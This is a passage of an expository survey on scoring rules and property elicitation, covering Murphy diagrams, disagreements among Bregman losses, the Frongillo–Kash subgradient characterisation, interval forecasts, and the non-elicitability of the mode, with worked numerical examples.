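Each family contains infinitely many losses, and a client who has settled on the mean still has to pick one. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, reduced each family to a list of elementary losses with a single parameter θ. For the mean, the elementary loss is

L_θ(r, y) = |y − θ| if θ lies between r and y, and 0 otherwise.

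Suppose an investor can buy an asset for θ, and does so if the forecast r of its eventual value y is above θ. When r and y are on the same side of θ, the forecast leads to the right decision. When they are on opposite sides, the investor either overpays by θ − y or misses a gain of y − θ, and the elementary loss is the cost of that mistake.

A Bregman loss with smooth f is a weighted total of these costs. If r is below y, integrating by parts gives

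f(y) − f(r) − f′(r)(y − r) = ∫ from r to y of f″(θ)(y − θ) dθ,

and the case of r above y is similar. The weight on the threshold θ is f″(θ). Squared error gives every threshold the same weight. The QLIKE loss, y/r − log(y/r) − 1, which economists often use for forecasts of volatility, has the weight 1/θ² and so mostly reflects decisions at low thresholds. If the outcome is 0 or 1, these are the weights on thresholds that Schervish found for probability forecasts.

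For quantiles, the elementary loss is α if r ≤ θ < y and 1 − α if y ≤ θ < r, and the weight is the slope of g. This describes a bet that the outcome will exceed θ, with a fixed gain and a fixed loss. For expectiles, the elementary loss multiplies |y − θ| by α or 1 − α in the same two cases, and Ehm and colleagues interpret it in terms of taxes. Suppose the state takes half of an investor's profits but allows no deduction for losses. The investor should then buy an asset only if the ⅓-expectile of its value exceeds its price. For an asset worth 1, 4 or 10 with the bakery's probabilities, this expectile is 4. At a price of 4, the expected profit after tax is 0.3 × 6 × ½ = 0.9, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The asset's mean value is 4.9, so the tax makes the investor turn down prices between 4 and 4.9, which would be profitable on average before tax.

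Because every loss in the family is a weighted total of elementary losses, a forecast that does at least as well as another at every threshold does at least as well under every loss in the family. The converse also holds, because a forecast that does worse at some threshold also does worse under a loss that puts nearly all its weight near that threshold. Ehm and colleagues plot the average elementary loss against the threshold θ in a Murphy diagram, named after Allan Murphy, who drew similar plots for weather forecasts in 1977. For the mean, the area under the curve is half the average squared error. With finitely many forecasts, the curves need to be compared only at the reported values and just below them, because the difference between two curves is linear between reported values.

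In practice the curves often cross. In an artificial data set that imitates ten people forecasting 21 world events, only three of the 45 pairs have one forecaster who is at least as good as the other at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues also compared US inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers over 129 quarters. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers forecast more accurately during the high inflation before 1992. At every threshold, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But when forecasting the probability of a recession, the professionals beat a statistical model based on interest rates at every threshold over 186 quarters.

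### When losses for the same property disagree

Patton showed that two forecasters rank the same under every loss in a family if both use correct models with no estimation error in the parameters and one of them knows everything the other knows. Under these conditions, the forecaster with the lower squared error also has the lower expected loss under every other Bregman loss.

A short argument shows why. Let R be the report of a forecaster who gives the correct mean for the available information. Among the occasions with the same report, the outcomes then average to that report, so the term f′(R)(Y − R) has mean zero and the expected loss is

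E f(Y) − E f(R).

The less informed forecaster's report is the better informed forecaster's report averaged over the information that only the better informed one has. Averaging never increases the mean of a convex function, so E f(R) is at least as large for the better informed forecaster, whichever convex f the client chose.

The argument fails if each forecaster knows something that the other does not. In one of Patton's examples, the outcome is the sum of a fair coin flip worth 1 or −1, a crisis effect of −5 that occurs with probability 0.05, and standard normal noise. The local forecaster sees only the coin and reports 0.75 or −1.25. The crisis forecaster knows only whether there is a crisis and reports −5 or 0. Both report the correct mean given what they know. The crisis forecaster has the lower expected squared error, 2.00 against 2.19, but the local forecaster has the lower expected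 loss under the Bregman loss with f(x) = exp(x/2), 0.224 against 0.265.

The reversal occurs because the exponential loss puts more weight on high thresholds, where knowing about crises is of little use. At thresholds between 0 and 0.75, only the local forecaster's report is ever high enough to justify investing. At thresholds between −5 and −1.25, only the crisis forecaster ever warns against investing.

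Errors in the models have the same effect. Patton simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous five, and fitted two models to 36 observations at a time. One used all five lags, which is correct, and the other used only two, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate. The five-lag model did better under squared error and similar losses, while the two-lag model did better under exponential losses f(x) = exp(ax) with |a| above about 0.4.

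The loss also affects the fit when the model is wrong. Suppose Y = X² plus noise, where X is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and a forecaster fits a straight line. Patton's formulas give the following lines in the limit of unlimited data.

| Loss used for fitting | Fitted line |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 2X |
| Exponential, a = −0.5 | 0.75 + X |
| Exponential, a = 0.25 | −3 + 4X |

All three losses elicit the mean and would recover it if the model included X². No straight line equals the mean everywhere, so minimizing each loss gives the line that fits best where that loss's weight is greatest.

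Patton concludes that naming the property is not enough and that clients should announce the exact loss. This is good advice when a single client pays for the forecasts and knows what they are for. Ehm and colleagues agree that anyone who pays forecasters should disclose the loss, but note that a national weather service has many users with different costs, some of them unknown or confidential. For such a service, comparing forecasts at every threshold is more informative than using any single loss. The curves might cross by chance, and *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) develops tests of whether one forecast outperforms another under all the losses for an expectile or a quantile. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2020) gives tests for whole ranges of losses, including those plotted in Murphy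 diagrams.

This ambiguity disappears in at least one setting. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* considers forecasts of shares that add up to 1, such as market shares. An average of such shares can be defined using the Fisher–Rao distance, which treats the simplex of possible shares as part of a sphere. With three or more categories, all the losses that elicit this average rank any two forecasters in the same order. With two categories, the space has no curvature, and rankings can depend on the loss.

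### Practice in 2026

Hydrologists usually judge a model of river flow by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which dates from 1970. It is 1 minus the ratio

Σ (rᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where the sums run over the days in a series and ȳ is the average observed flow. For a single series that has already been observed, the denominator is fixed, so the ratio ranks models as squared error does. But many studies average the ratio over hundreds of rivers. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, point out that the denominator then acts as a weight that depends on the outcome. By the reweighting rule, the loss elicits a weighted mean in which series with little variation count most.

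For example, suppose a river's flows on two successive days are equally likely to be 1 and 3 (a dry spell) or 6 and 12 (a wet spell). The denominator is 2 for the dry spell and 18 for the wet one, so the dry spell gets nine times the weight. The best report is therefore 1.5 and 3.9, while the mean flows are 3.5 and 7.5. A model trained on this loss will underestimate the mean flow on both days.

The weighted and plain means agree if the joint distribution of the flows is symmetric around a constant level. In long series they can also agree approximately, because the variation within each series may settle near a common value. Tyralis and Papacharalampous simulated 10,000 series of length 100. With independent normal values, the two means had the same losses to the precision reported. With skewed, log-normal values, the means still differed, and each did better under its own loss. If some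 series vary much more than others and have different means, the weighted and plain means differ however long the series are.

Insurers often compare models by the Gini score, which measures how well a model separates high risks from low ones. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, show that this score uses weights that depend on the model's own predictions, so it applies a different criterion to each model. They recommend Bregman losses instead. They also recall that, when two models are both correct on average at each value they predict, one can beat the other under every Bregman loss only if the Lorenz curves of their predictions don't cross. These curves, which show what share of the total the lowest predictions account for, nearly always cross in practice.

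Once the loss is fixed, an average can still hide why one forecast is better. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, divide it into three parts:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

A linear regression of the outcomes on the forecasts corrects the forecasts and lets us split their loss into three parts. Miscalibration is the reduction in loss from this correction. Discrimination is how much lower the loss of the corrected forecasts is than that of the best constant forecast. Uncertainty is the loss of that constant forecast, which is the same for all competitors.

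Dimitriadis and Puke apply this to forecasts of the daily variance of a US stock index future from 2008 to 2022, with QLIKE as the loss. The HAR model uses price movements within each day, while the standard GARCH model uses daily returns.

| Model | Average loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 |
| GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 |

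HAR has a lower loss than GARCH because it is much better at telling calm days from turbulent ones, but it fails a standard calibration test that GARCH passes. The same conflict arises for the 1% quantile of returns, which banks report to regulators. Of the three methods that Dimitriadis and Puke compared, only one passes the calibration test, and it has the highest loss. That method takes the quantile of the previous 250 trading days. Banking rules rely on calibration tests, so they risk rewarding banks for using a method that is slow to react to a crisis.

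## 2012 to 2021: elicitable properties as subgradients of a convex function

By 2012 there were separate theorems for reports of a whole distribution, reports of expected values and reports chosen from a finite list of answers. In each theorem the losses came from a convex function and its tangents. Frongillo and Kash found a single theorem that describes every elicitable property, whether the correct report is a number, a list of numbers, an interval or a word. Their paper first appeared in 2012 and was published in a journal in 2021. The journal version covers only reports of a whole distribution and reports chosen from a finite list, and Frongillo and Kash refer readers to a 2019 version for the general theorem.

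### Matching reports with subgradients

The theorem is easiest to state with scores, because the best attainable expected score is a convex function of the forecaster's belief. It requires that no report be redundant. A report is redundant if its level set lies inside another report's, so that the other report is correct whenever the first is. For example, when the outcome is 0 or 1, ¼ is a median only if both outcomes are equally likely, and then 0 is a median too. The client therefore loses nothing by removing ¼ from the allowed reports.

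A property Γ without redundant reports is elicitable exactly when there is a convex function G on the set of distributions, and a one-to-one matching of each report r with a subgradient d_r of G, such that

r ∈ Γ(p) exactly when d_r ∈ ∂G(p),

where ∂G(p) is the subdifferential of G at p. The score that elicits Γ is

S(r, y) = G(p_r) + d_r(y) − d_r · p_r,

where p_r is any distribution for which r is correct. This is Savage's tangent formula with p_r in place of the reported distribution. Over the triangle of distributions, each report is a plane that touches the graph of G from below, and the report's level set is the region where the plane touches.

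### Why sharing a report makes G flat

The proof uses a lemma about planes that touch a convex graph at two points. Suppose that d is a subgradient of G at p. Then d is also a subgradient at p′ exactly when

G(p′) − G(p) = d · (p′ − p).

If d is a subgradient at both points, the definition of a subgradient gives two inequalities,

G(p′) ≥ G(p) + d · (p′ − p) and G(p) ≥ G(p′) + d · (p − p′),

and together they force equality. Conversely, if the equation holds, the plane that touches the graph at p also meets it at p′. Since this plane never rises above the graph, d is a subgradient at p′ as well. In either case G is flat from p to p′, meaning that its graph is straight there (though it may slope), by the same argument as for strictly proper scores.

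Now suppose that G and the matching are given. A forecaster who believes p and reports r has the expected score

S(r; p) = G(p_r) + d_r · (p − p_r).

This is at most G(p), because d_r is a subgradient at p_r. By the lemma, it equals G(p) exactly when d_r is also a subgradient at p, that is, when r is correct. Every distribution has at least one correct report, so the highest expected score is G(p), and only the correct reports attain it.

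For the other direction, suppose a score S elicits Γ. Let G(p) be the highest expected score that a forecaster who believes p can attain, and let d_r be the list of scores S(r, y), one for each outcome y. As with proper scores, G is convex, and d_r is a subgradient wherever r is correct. Conversely, if d_r is a subgradient at p, then by the lemma the plane of r, which touches the graph of G at p_r, also touches it at p. So r attains the highest expected score at p and is correct there. Two reports with identical scores would have identical level sets, making one redundant, so the matching is one-to-one.

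### The earlier theorems as shapes of G

If G is strictly convex, no plane touches it at more than one distribution. Each level set then contains a single distribution, and the forecaster reports the whole belief.

To elicit only the mean, the client needs a G that is flat wherever the mean is constant. For the parcel, which is delayed by 0, 1 or 8 days with probabilities a, b and c, one choice is the square of the mean, G = (b + 8c)². Its graph over the triangle is a curved trough, straight along every line on which the mean is constant. For a report of 2.1 days, the client pays 4.2y − 4.41 if the delay is y days. The corresponding plane touches the trough along the whole line of distributions with a mean of 2.1. Replacing the square with another strictly convex function of the mean gives the payments that correspond to the other Bregman losses.

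If the convex function G is made of finitely many linear pieces, the property it defines has finitely many possible answers. The graph of G is the roof from Lambert and Shoham's theorem turned upside down, and the regions below the linear pieces form a power diagram.

G can also be curved in one place and linear in another. Suppose a farmer wants to know the exact probability q of frost when it is below 0.2, but otherwise only that it is at least 0.2. The correct report is the smaller of q and 0.2. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues does not cover this property because the correct report is the same for every q from 0.2 up. A suitable G equals q² up to 0.2 and then follows the tangent, 0.4q − 0.04. The resulting score is the quadratic score with reports above 0.2 forbidden.

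At a corner of G, the client can also choose which subgradients to offer. For an outcome of 0 or 1, let G be the V-shaped function |q − ½|. If the client offers only the slopes −1 and 1, the loss elicits the more likely outcome. If the client also offers every slope in between, the possible reports again include the redundant medians.

### Reports as purchases

Frongillo and Kash also rewrite the score as

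S(r; p) = d_r · p − G\*(d_r), where G\*(d) is the maximum over p of d · p − G(p).

The function G\* is the convex conjugate of G. In this form, the forecaster buys a bet for G\*(d_r) that pays d_r(y) if the outcome is y. With two outcomes and G(q) = q², a bet that pays d if the event happens costs d²/4. A forecaster who believes the event has probability 0.7 buys a bet that pays 1.4 for 0.49 and expects to receive 0.98, so the expected profit is 0.49, the same as under the quadratic score.

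Some prediction markets work this way, selling bets at prices set by a convex cost function, and each purchase reveals the trader's belief. The theorem also applies to ordinary sales, where a buyer's private values for goods replace the forecaster's probabilities. The seller posts a menu of goods and prices, and G is the buyer's surplus.

### Three tests

Facts about the subgradients of convex functions now give tests for elicitability. For instance, a plane that touches a convex graph from below at two points touches it everywhere between them, so the level sets of an elicitable property must be convex. The mixture argument reaches the same conclusion, which Lambert and his co-authors used to show that the variance, skewness and kurtosis are not elicitable.

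An elicitable property without redundant reports must have a unique correct report at almost every distribution. This is because, in finitely many dimensions, a convex function has a gradient everywhere except on a set with zero length, area (as on the triangle) or volume. Wherever G has a gradient, only one plane touches its graph, so only one report can be correct. With one variable, the exceptions are corners, where the slope jumps. Since the slope never decreases from left to right, different corners skip separate ranges of slopes. Each range contains a rational number, so there are at most countably many corners. Medians and most likely outcomes meet the uniqueness condition, since their ties occur only on boundaries.

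The last test is that level sets must be closed, meaning that they contain their limits, provided that G doesn't jump. If r is correct at each of a sequence of distributions that converge to p, the plane of r touches the graph of G above all of them. Since G doesn't jump at p, the plane touches the graph there too, so r is correct at p. A convex function on the simplex can jump only at the boundary, and Frongillo and Kash call the assumption that it doesn't "generally mild".

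This condition implies that no loss elicits a probability rounded down. If a client wants the probability of rain rounded down to a whole tenth, the correct report is 0.3 for every probability from 0.3 up to, but not including, 0.4. If the client instead accepts both 0.3 and 0.4 when the probability is exactly 0.4, and treats the other cut points the same way, the level sets are closed intervals and the property is elicitable.

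### Intervals that contain 90% of the probability

Forecasters often give a range that should contain the outcome with 90% probability. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham showed in 2008 that no loss elicits such a range when there are finitely many outcomes. The uniqueness test extends this result to outcomes whose distribution has a density.

Suppose a courier will arrive within the next three hours. The probabilities for the three hours are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and within each hour all times are equally likely. Consider an interval that leaves out the first u hours and the last v hours, where u and v are at most 1. It contains 90% of the probability when

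u p₁ + v p₃ = 0.1.

For given u and v, this equation describes a line across the triangle of distributions. Different intervals have different lines, but many of these lines pass through the same point. For example, if the three hours are equally likely, any u and v that add up to 0.3 give a correct interval. Infinitely many intervals are correct whenever p₁ and p₃ are positive and add up to more than 0.1. This is true over most of the triangle, so the property fails the test.

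*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) gives a direct proof that needs only two distributions. In the courier example, suppose the hourly probabilities are either (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The interval from 0.2 to 2.8 hours contains 90% under both, so it is correct for both. The interval from 0.4 to 3 hours contains 84% under the first and 96% under the second, so it is correct for neither, but it contains exactly 90% under their even mixture and is correct for that. This cannot happen with an elicitable property, because when two distributions share a correct report, every correct report for their mixture is also correct for both of them.

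A client can avoid the problem by asking for the complete set of intervals that contain at least the required probability. Fissler and colleagues prove that a loss can elicit this set for suitable classes of distributions. In effect, the forecaster states whether each interval contains enough probability, and the loss adds up the penalties for wrong answers.

The usual solution is to ask for the interval from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. A client can elicit both ends by adding two pinball losses, one for each quantile. With the right scaling, the sum is the length of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Robert Winkler studied this loss in 1972, and recent forecasting competitions have used versions of it. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, among weighted sums of losses for the two quantiles, it is essentially the only one that treats misses above and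 below alike and does not change when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount.

With whole-number outcomes, however, intervals that differ greatly in coverage can all minimize the expected loss. In Brehmer and Gneiting's example, the outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For an 80% interval, the penalty for a miss is 10 times the distance from the outcome to the interval. The intervals from 1 to 2 and from 0 to 3 both have the minimum expected loss of 3, though the first contains 80% of the probability and the second all of it.

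### The smallest interval

Another way to choose among the 90% intervals is to take the shortest. Frongillo and Kash resolved an open question by showing that no loss can elicit the shortest interval if the possible distributions include all those with piecewise constant densities with finitely many pieces.

One of Brehmer and Gneiting's examples shows why. Suppose the courier arrives during the first hour with probability 0.9, and otherwise at a time uniformly distributed between hours 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is the first hour. Now move a small probability ε from the first hour to the second. The first hour then contains less than 90% of the probability, so the shortest interval becomes the first two hours, however small ε is.

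Suppose some loss elicits the shortest interval. The expected loss of reporting two hours minus that of reporting one hour is linear in ε. It is negative for every small positive ε, so it cannot be positive at ε = 0. But it must be positive there, because the one-hour interval is the only correct report. The same argument applies if the client asks only for the interval's length, which jumps from one hour to two.

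The example relies on a density with a gap between hours 1 and 2. Brehmer and Gneiting prove the same result for other classes of densities with gaps, and for whole-number outcomes when the possible distributions include all those with a single peak at a given positive number. They leave open the case in which every density is positive everywhere, including mixtures of normal distributions. Asking for the full set of shortest intervals doesn't always help, since Fissler and colleagues found classes of distributions for which no loss elicits either a single shortest interval or the full set.

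### Many functions with the same flat regions

The theorem gives conditions for a suitable G to exist, but it does not identify every suitable G, and each one gives a different loss. Multiplying G by a positive constant or adding a linear function keeps the same flat regions, but so can other changes. Frongillo and Kash note that for a forecaster who reports a single number t exactly, both t²/2 and t²/2 + |t| work, even though the second has a corner at zero. They pose the problem of finding every convex function with the same flat regions as a given one. For finite lists of answers, Borgwardt and Frongillo's linear program solves this problem, since each choice of multipliers it permits corresponds to one G. For the mean, the strictly convex functions of the mean are essentially the only possibilities. The general problem was still open in the 2019 version.

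The theorem also does not give an easy test for properties that consist of several numbers. With one number, integrating an identification function produces a candidate loss. With two or more, each report needs a slope in several directions, and the slopes must fit together so that following them around any loop returns to the starting height. The pinwheel of convex cells failed for a similar reason. Frongillo and Kash describe their later work as "several results towards" a characterisation of such properties. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* noted in 2026, on the related question of how many numbers a report needs, that the known characterisations were still most complete in one dimension.

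### Forecasters with a set of distributions

The theorem assumes that the forecaster's belief is a single distribution. A cautious forecaster might say only that the probability of rain is between 0 and 0.5. Bailie and Derr (2025), in *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities*, study forecasters who hold a set of distributions and choose the report with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set. They are motivated by machine learning methods that guard against the worst of several possible data sources.

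Under squared error, a report r has expected loss r² + q(1 − 2r) when the probability of rain is q. If q can be anything from 0 to 0.5, the worst case is q = 0.5 for a report below one half and q = 0 for a report above it. The report with the smallest worst-case loss is therefore 0.5, the same report a forecaster would make if they were sure that q is 0.5.

Bailie and Derr show that this happens whenever there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded, and the set of distributions is closed and convex. The best report is always correct for the distribution with the highest Bayes risk in the set, the hardest one to forecast. In the example, this is the distribution with the largest variance. A loss therefore cannot reveal how large the set is. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.3 will report 0.3, and so will someone certain that it is 0.3. No one has yet fully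 described what losses can elicit from such forecasters.

### Payments based on indirect evidence

In other cases the client never observes the quantity of interest. For example, a regulator may want to know the fraction θ of patients for whom a drug works, but can see only a few trials. Azrieli and colleagues let the company report its whole belief about θ, and ask which features of that belief the regulator can give the company a strict incentive to reveal.

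Any belief about θ implies a distribution over the possible trial results, and the company's expected payment for any report depends only on that distribution. So no payment rule can distinguish two beliefs that imply the same distribution. Azrieli and colleagues prove that this is the only obstacle, and that a single payment rule can elicit the entire distribution of results. In the subgradient theorem, G must be flat across all beliefs that imply the same distribution of results.

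With one trial, the probability of success determines the distribution of results, and it equals the mean of θ. With two trials, the probability that both succeed is the mean of θ², so the regulator can also learn the variance. But the regulator cannot learn the median or the mode from any finite number of trials. For example, a company might be sure that θ is 0.5, or might think it is 0.4 with probability 2/3 and 0.7 otherwise. The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, but a single trial succeeds with probability 0.5 under both beliefs. More trials can distinguish these two beliefs, but for any fixed number of trials, other pairs of beliefs with different medians give the same distribution of results.

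How much the client can learn depends on how the data relate to the quantity, as well as on the number of observations. Suppose an army has an unknown number N of tanks, numbered from 1 to N, and the client observes the number on one randomly chosen tank. To elicit the probability that N is at most m, the client assigns the value 1 to every tank number up to m, the value −m to the number m + 1, and 0 to all higher numbers. If N is at most m, the value is always 1. If N is larger, the value averages 0, because the m values of 1 cancel the single −m. The mean value under the forecaster's belief is therefore the forecaster's probability that N is at most m. Because this works for every m, observing one tank is enough to elicit the forecaster's entire belief about N.

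## 2014 to 2026: the mode of a density

People asked for a forecast often give the value they think most likely. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) cites an experiment in which participants had to summarise their beliefs in one number and chose the mode more often than any other measure. The Bank of England has published the mode of its inflation forecasts alongside the mean and the median.

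The 0–1 loss elicits the mode when there are finitely many outcomes. If the outcome has a density, the mode is the point where the density is highest. The 0–1 loss can't elicit this mode because the outcome equals any given report with probability zero, so every report has an expected loss of 1.

The convexity test doesn't rule out that some other loss elicits the mode. If two densities are both highest at r, so is every mixture of them, so the level sets are convex. Frongillo and Waggoner recall that researchers nevertheless widely believed that no loss could elicit the mode. Gneiting's paper on point forecasts left the question open, and Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that no loss elicits the mode when the outcome can have any density.

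### A tall peak with almost no probability

A density can be highest on a peak that contains almost none of the probability. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) write in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that Heinrich's proof relies on this fact. A simple version of the argument needs only two reports.

Suppose a courier arrives within two hours, with a triangular density that rises to a height of 1 at one hour and falls back to zero. Suppose also that, with a small probability w, the courier instead arrives in a window w hours long centered on hour 5, again with a triangular density. A triangle with base w and area w has height 2, so the combined density has a height of 1 − w at one hour and 2 at five hours. Its mode is therefore 5, however small w is. If w is 0.001, the window lasts 3.6 seconds, and there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 deliveries falls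 in it.

Suppose some loss L elicits the mode, and let D(y) = L(5, y) − L(1, y) be the extra loss from reporting 5 instead of 1. Under f the mode is 1, so D has a positive expected value. Under the combined density the mode is 5, so

(1 − w) E_f D(Y) + w E_u D(Y) < 0,

where u is the density of the late arrivals. The second term is an integral of D over the window, with weights that never exceed 2. Because expected losses are finite, this integral shrinks to zero with the window. The first term approaches E_f D(Y), which therefore cannot be positive. But it is positive, so no such loss exists.

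### Densities with a single peak

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler doubted that this result mattered much in applied work, where it is usually reasonable to assume a continuous density with only one local maximum. Such a density, called strongly unimodal, rises up to its mode and falls after it, so it cannot have a separate spike. They proved that the mode is still not elicitable for these densities, even if all of them are smooth.

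Their proof uses densities that are almost flat. On the interval from 0 to 2, the densities 0.49 + 0.01x and 0.51 − 0.01x are nearly the same. Their means differ by only 0.013, but the first has its mode at 2 and the second at 0. (Steep sides at the ends would make both continuous on the whole line.) Convex level sets are not enough here because the mode violates the continuity assumption in the theorem of Steinwart and colleagues, which requires that a small total difference between two densities change the property only slightly.

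Suppose a loss L elicits the mode. Take two reports x₁ < x₂ and an interval from a to b that contains both. A sequence of single-peaked densities with mode x₁ can flatten out towards the uniform density on this interval. Report x₁ is better than x₂ under every density in the sequence, so it is at least as good under the uniform one. A second sequence, with mode x₂, gives the opposite conclusion. The two reports therefore tie under the uniform density:

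∫ from a to b of L(x₁, y) dy = ∫ from a to b of L(x₂, y) dy.

This holds for every a ≤ x₁ and every b ≥ x₂. Increasing b from x₂ must add the same amount to both sides, so the two reports have the same loss for almost every outcome above x₂. Likewise, they have the same loss for almost every outcome below x₁, so their losses can differ only for outcomes between the two reports, apart from a set of measure zero.

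For a given outcome y, the loss can therefore change only when the report passes y. It equals some A(y) for reports below y and some B(y) for reports above y. Setting a = x₁ and b = x₂ in the equation shows that A and B have the same integral over every interval, so they are equal almost everywhere. All reports then have the same expected loss under every density, so L does not elicit the mode.

A similar argument rules out an identification function V. Its expected value at the report x would be zero for every density with mode x, and so also for the uniform density on any interval that contains x. Taking intervals that start or end at x shows that V(x, y) would be zero for almost every y. The expected value at x would then be zero for densities with other modes too, so V would not identify the mode.

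### Computing the mode from other reports

No loss elicits the variance, but a client can ask for the mean of Y and the mean of Y² and compute the variance from them. Dearborn and Frongillo (2019), in *On the indirect elicitability of the mode and modal interval*, asked whether the mode could likewise be computed from a longer list of numbers. They proved that no finite list is enough if the possible distributions include all those with a smooth, bounded density and a single highest point. This result requires the listed numbers to have a joint identification function. Without a condition of this kind, a client could in principle ask for one number that encodes the entire distribution.

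Densities with three narrow bumps of identical shape, centred at 0, 4 and 8, show why a single number such as the mean is not enough. The bump with the most probability is the highest.

| Probability at 0 | Probability at 4 | Probability at 8 | Mean | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 4 |

A client who knows only that the mean is 3.8 cannot tell which mode is correct.

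With k reported numbers, the identification function imposes k linear conditions on the weights of the bumps. Dearborn and Frongillo take more than k + 1 bumps with nearly equal weights and hold the first and tallest one fixed. This leaves more free weights than conditions, so they can change the weights without violating any condition. Because the weights start close together, another bump can become the tallest before any weight falls below zero. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives a distribution with the same k reports and a different mode.

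Dearborn and Frongillo extend the proof to mixtures of normal distributions with equal variances. The bumps in these mixtures overlap, so changing the weight of one also changes the density's height slightly at all the others, and the proof has to bound these effects. The method doesn't seem to work for densities with a single peak. Frongillo and Waggoner call that case perhaps the main open question about the mode.

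### The most probable interval

A forecaster can instead report the midpoint of the interval of a fixed width that has the highest probability. The loss is 1 if the outcome is more than ε from the report and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is

1 − P(r − ε ≤ Y ≤ r + ε).

The best report is the midpoint of the modal interval, the most probable interval of width 2ε. Brehmer and Gneiting show that this loss is essentially the only one that elicits the modal interval, up to rescaling and adding a term that depends only on the outcome.

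The answer depends on the width. Dearborn and Frongillo use an example in which the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.5 with probability 1/4, and otherwise from one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5. The density has a narrow peak of height 0.205 near −1.99, which is the mode, and a broad peak of height 0.199 near 2.

| Width of the interval | Highest probability near −2 | Highest probability near 2 | Best midpoint |
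|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0408 | 0.0399 | −1.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.0987 | 0.0993 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.196 | 2.00 |

The narrow peak wins only if the interval is short, since a longer one extends beyond it. (Dearborn and Frongillo's own table gives midpoints near −2 for the two longer widths as well, but those intervals are only the best ones in their neighbourhood.)

A short interval brings a different problem, because sampling error can put it near the wrong peak. Dearborn and Frongillo drew 10,000 observations from this distribution 1,000 times, following an earlier experiment by Heinrich. The interval that contained the most observations was closer to the true mode than to the other peak in only 447 of the 1,000 trials with a width of 0.2, and in 431 with a width of 0.002. At a width of 0.2, the two best intervals contain about 408 and 399 observations on average, a difference that chance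 can easily reverse.

The best midpoint, like the mode, can jump between distant values when the distribution changes slightly, so a jump does not by itself prevent elicitation. The probability of an interval changes only slightly when the distribution does, so the expected losses of the two midpoints can cross smoothly. The height of a density can change by any amount, because a tiny probability concentrated in a short enough interval makes a peak of any height.

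Dearborn and Frongillo's result about finite lists also covers these midpoints. If the bumps are far enough apart, an interval of the given width can touch only one of them, and the best interval is centred on the tallest. Its midpoint is then the mode, so the same proof applies.

### Peaks of a smoothed density

As the width shrinks to zero, the best midpoint approaches the mode. Dimitriadis and colleagues call a property asymptotically elicitable if it is the limit of elicitable properties in this way. The loss for the interval is unsuitable for their purpose, which is to test whether forecasts of the mode are rational, because its slope is zero wherever it has one. They replace it with

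L(r, y) = −(1/δ) K((r − y)/δ),

where K is a bell-shaped curve such as the normal density and δ sets its width. The expected loss is minus the height at r of a blurred version of the density, so the best report is the peak of the blurred density.

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that this peak converges to the mode as δ goes to zero if the density is bounded, has a single highest point and no arbitrarily steep slopes. The curve K must be positive everywhere and have a concave logarithm. If the density has only one peak, the derivative of the loss with respect to r is also an identification function for the blurred peak. A curve K that is zero beyond some distance could fail here, because the loss would have a slope of zero at a report far from all possible outcomes, making that report look correct.

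In the test, δ shrinks as the number of observations n grows. The test's precision improves at a rate of at most about n^(2/7), compared with n^(1/2) for a test of the mean. Dimitriadis and colleagues applied it to nearly 4,000 forecasts of personal income from a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They could reject the hypotheses that people had rationally reported their mean or their median, but not the hypothesis that they had reported their mode.

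A blurred peak can also be useful when δ stays fixed. In *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, Ramdas (2026) considers a buyer who pays a developer according to the result of an experiment on a new technology. The developer knows the average effect but not how much results vary. The payment compares a bell curve centred at the reported effect with the same curve centred at zero. If results are normally distributed, blurring widens their density without moving its peak, so the developer does best by reporting the true average, whatever the variance.

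For other distributions, a score of this kind elicits the location of the blurred density's highest peak, which can be far from the mode. In the example with two peaks, the peak near −2 is still higher after blurring with a normal curve of standard deviation 0.1, at 0.201 against 0.199. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the peak near 2 is higher, at 0.196 against 0.178.

### Properties made of several numbers

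The mode is not elicitable because it can change discontinuously as the density changes. A property that consists of several numbers may not be elicitable even if it is continuous and has convex level sets. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation*, settled an open problem by showing that convex level sets do not guarantee elicitability in general.

A twisted bundle of straws illustrates the difficulty. The distributions over four outcomes fill a tetrahedron, and the straws fill a round region at its centre. The central straw is upright, and the others lean sideways around it, all in the same rotational direction and without touching. The correct report for a distribution is the pair of coordinates where its straw crosses a fixed horizontal plane. Each level set is a straight segment and therefore convex, and the report changes continuously with the distribution.

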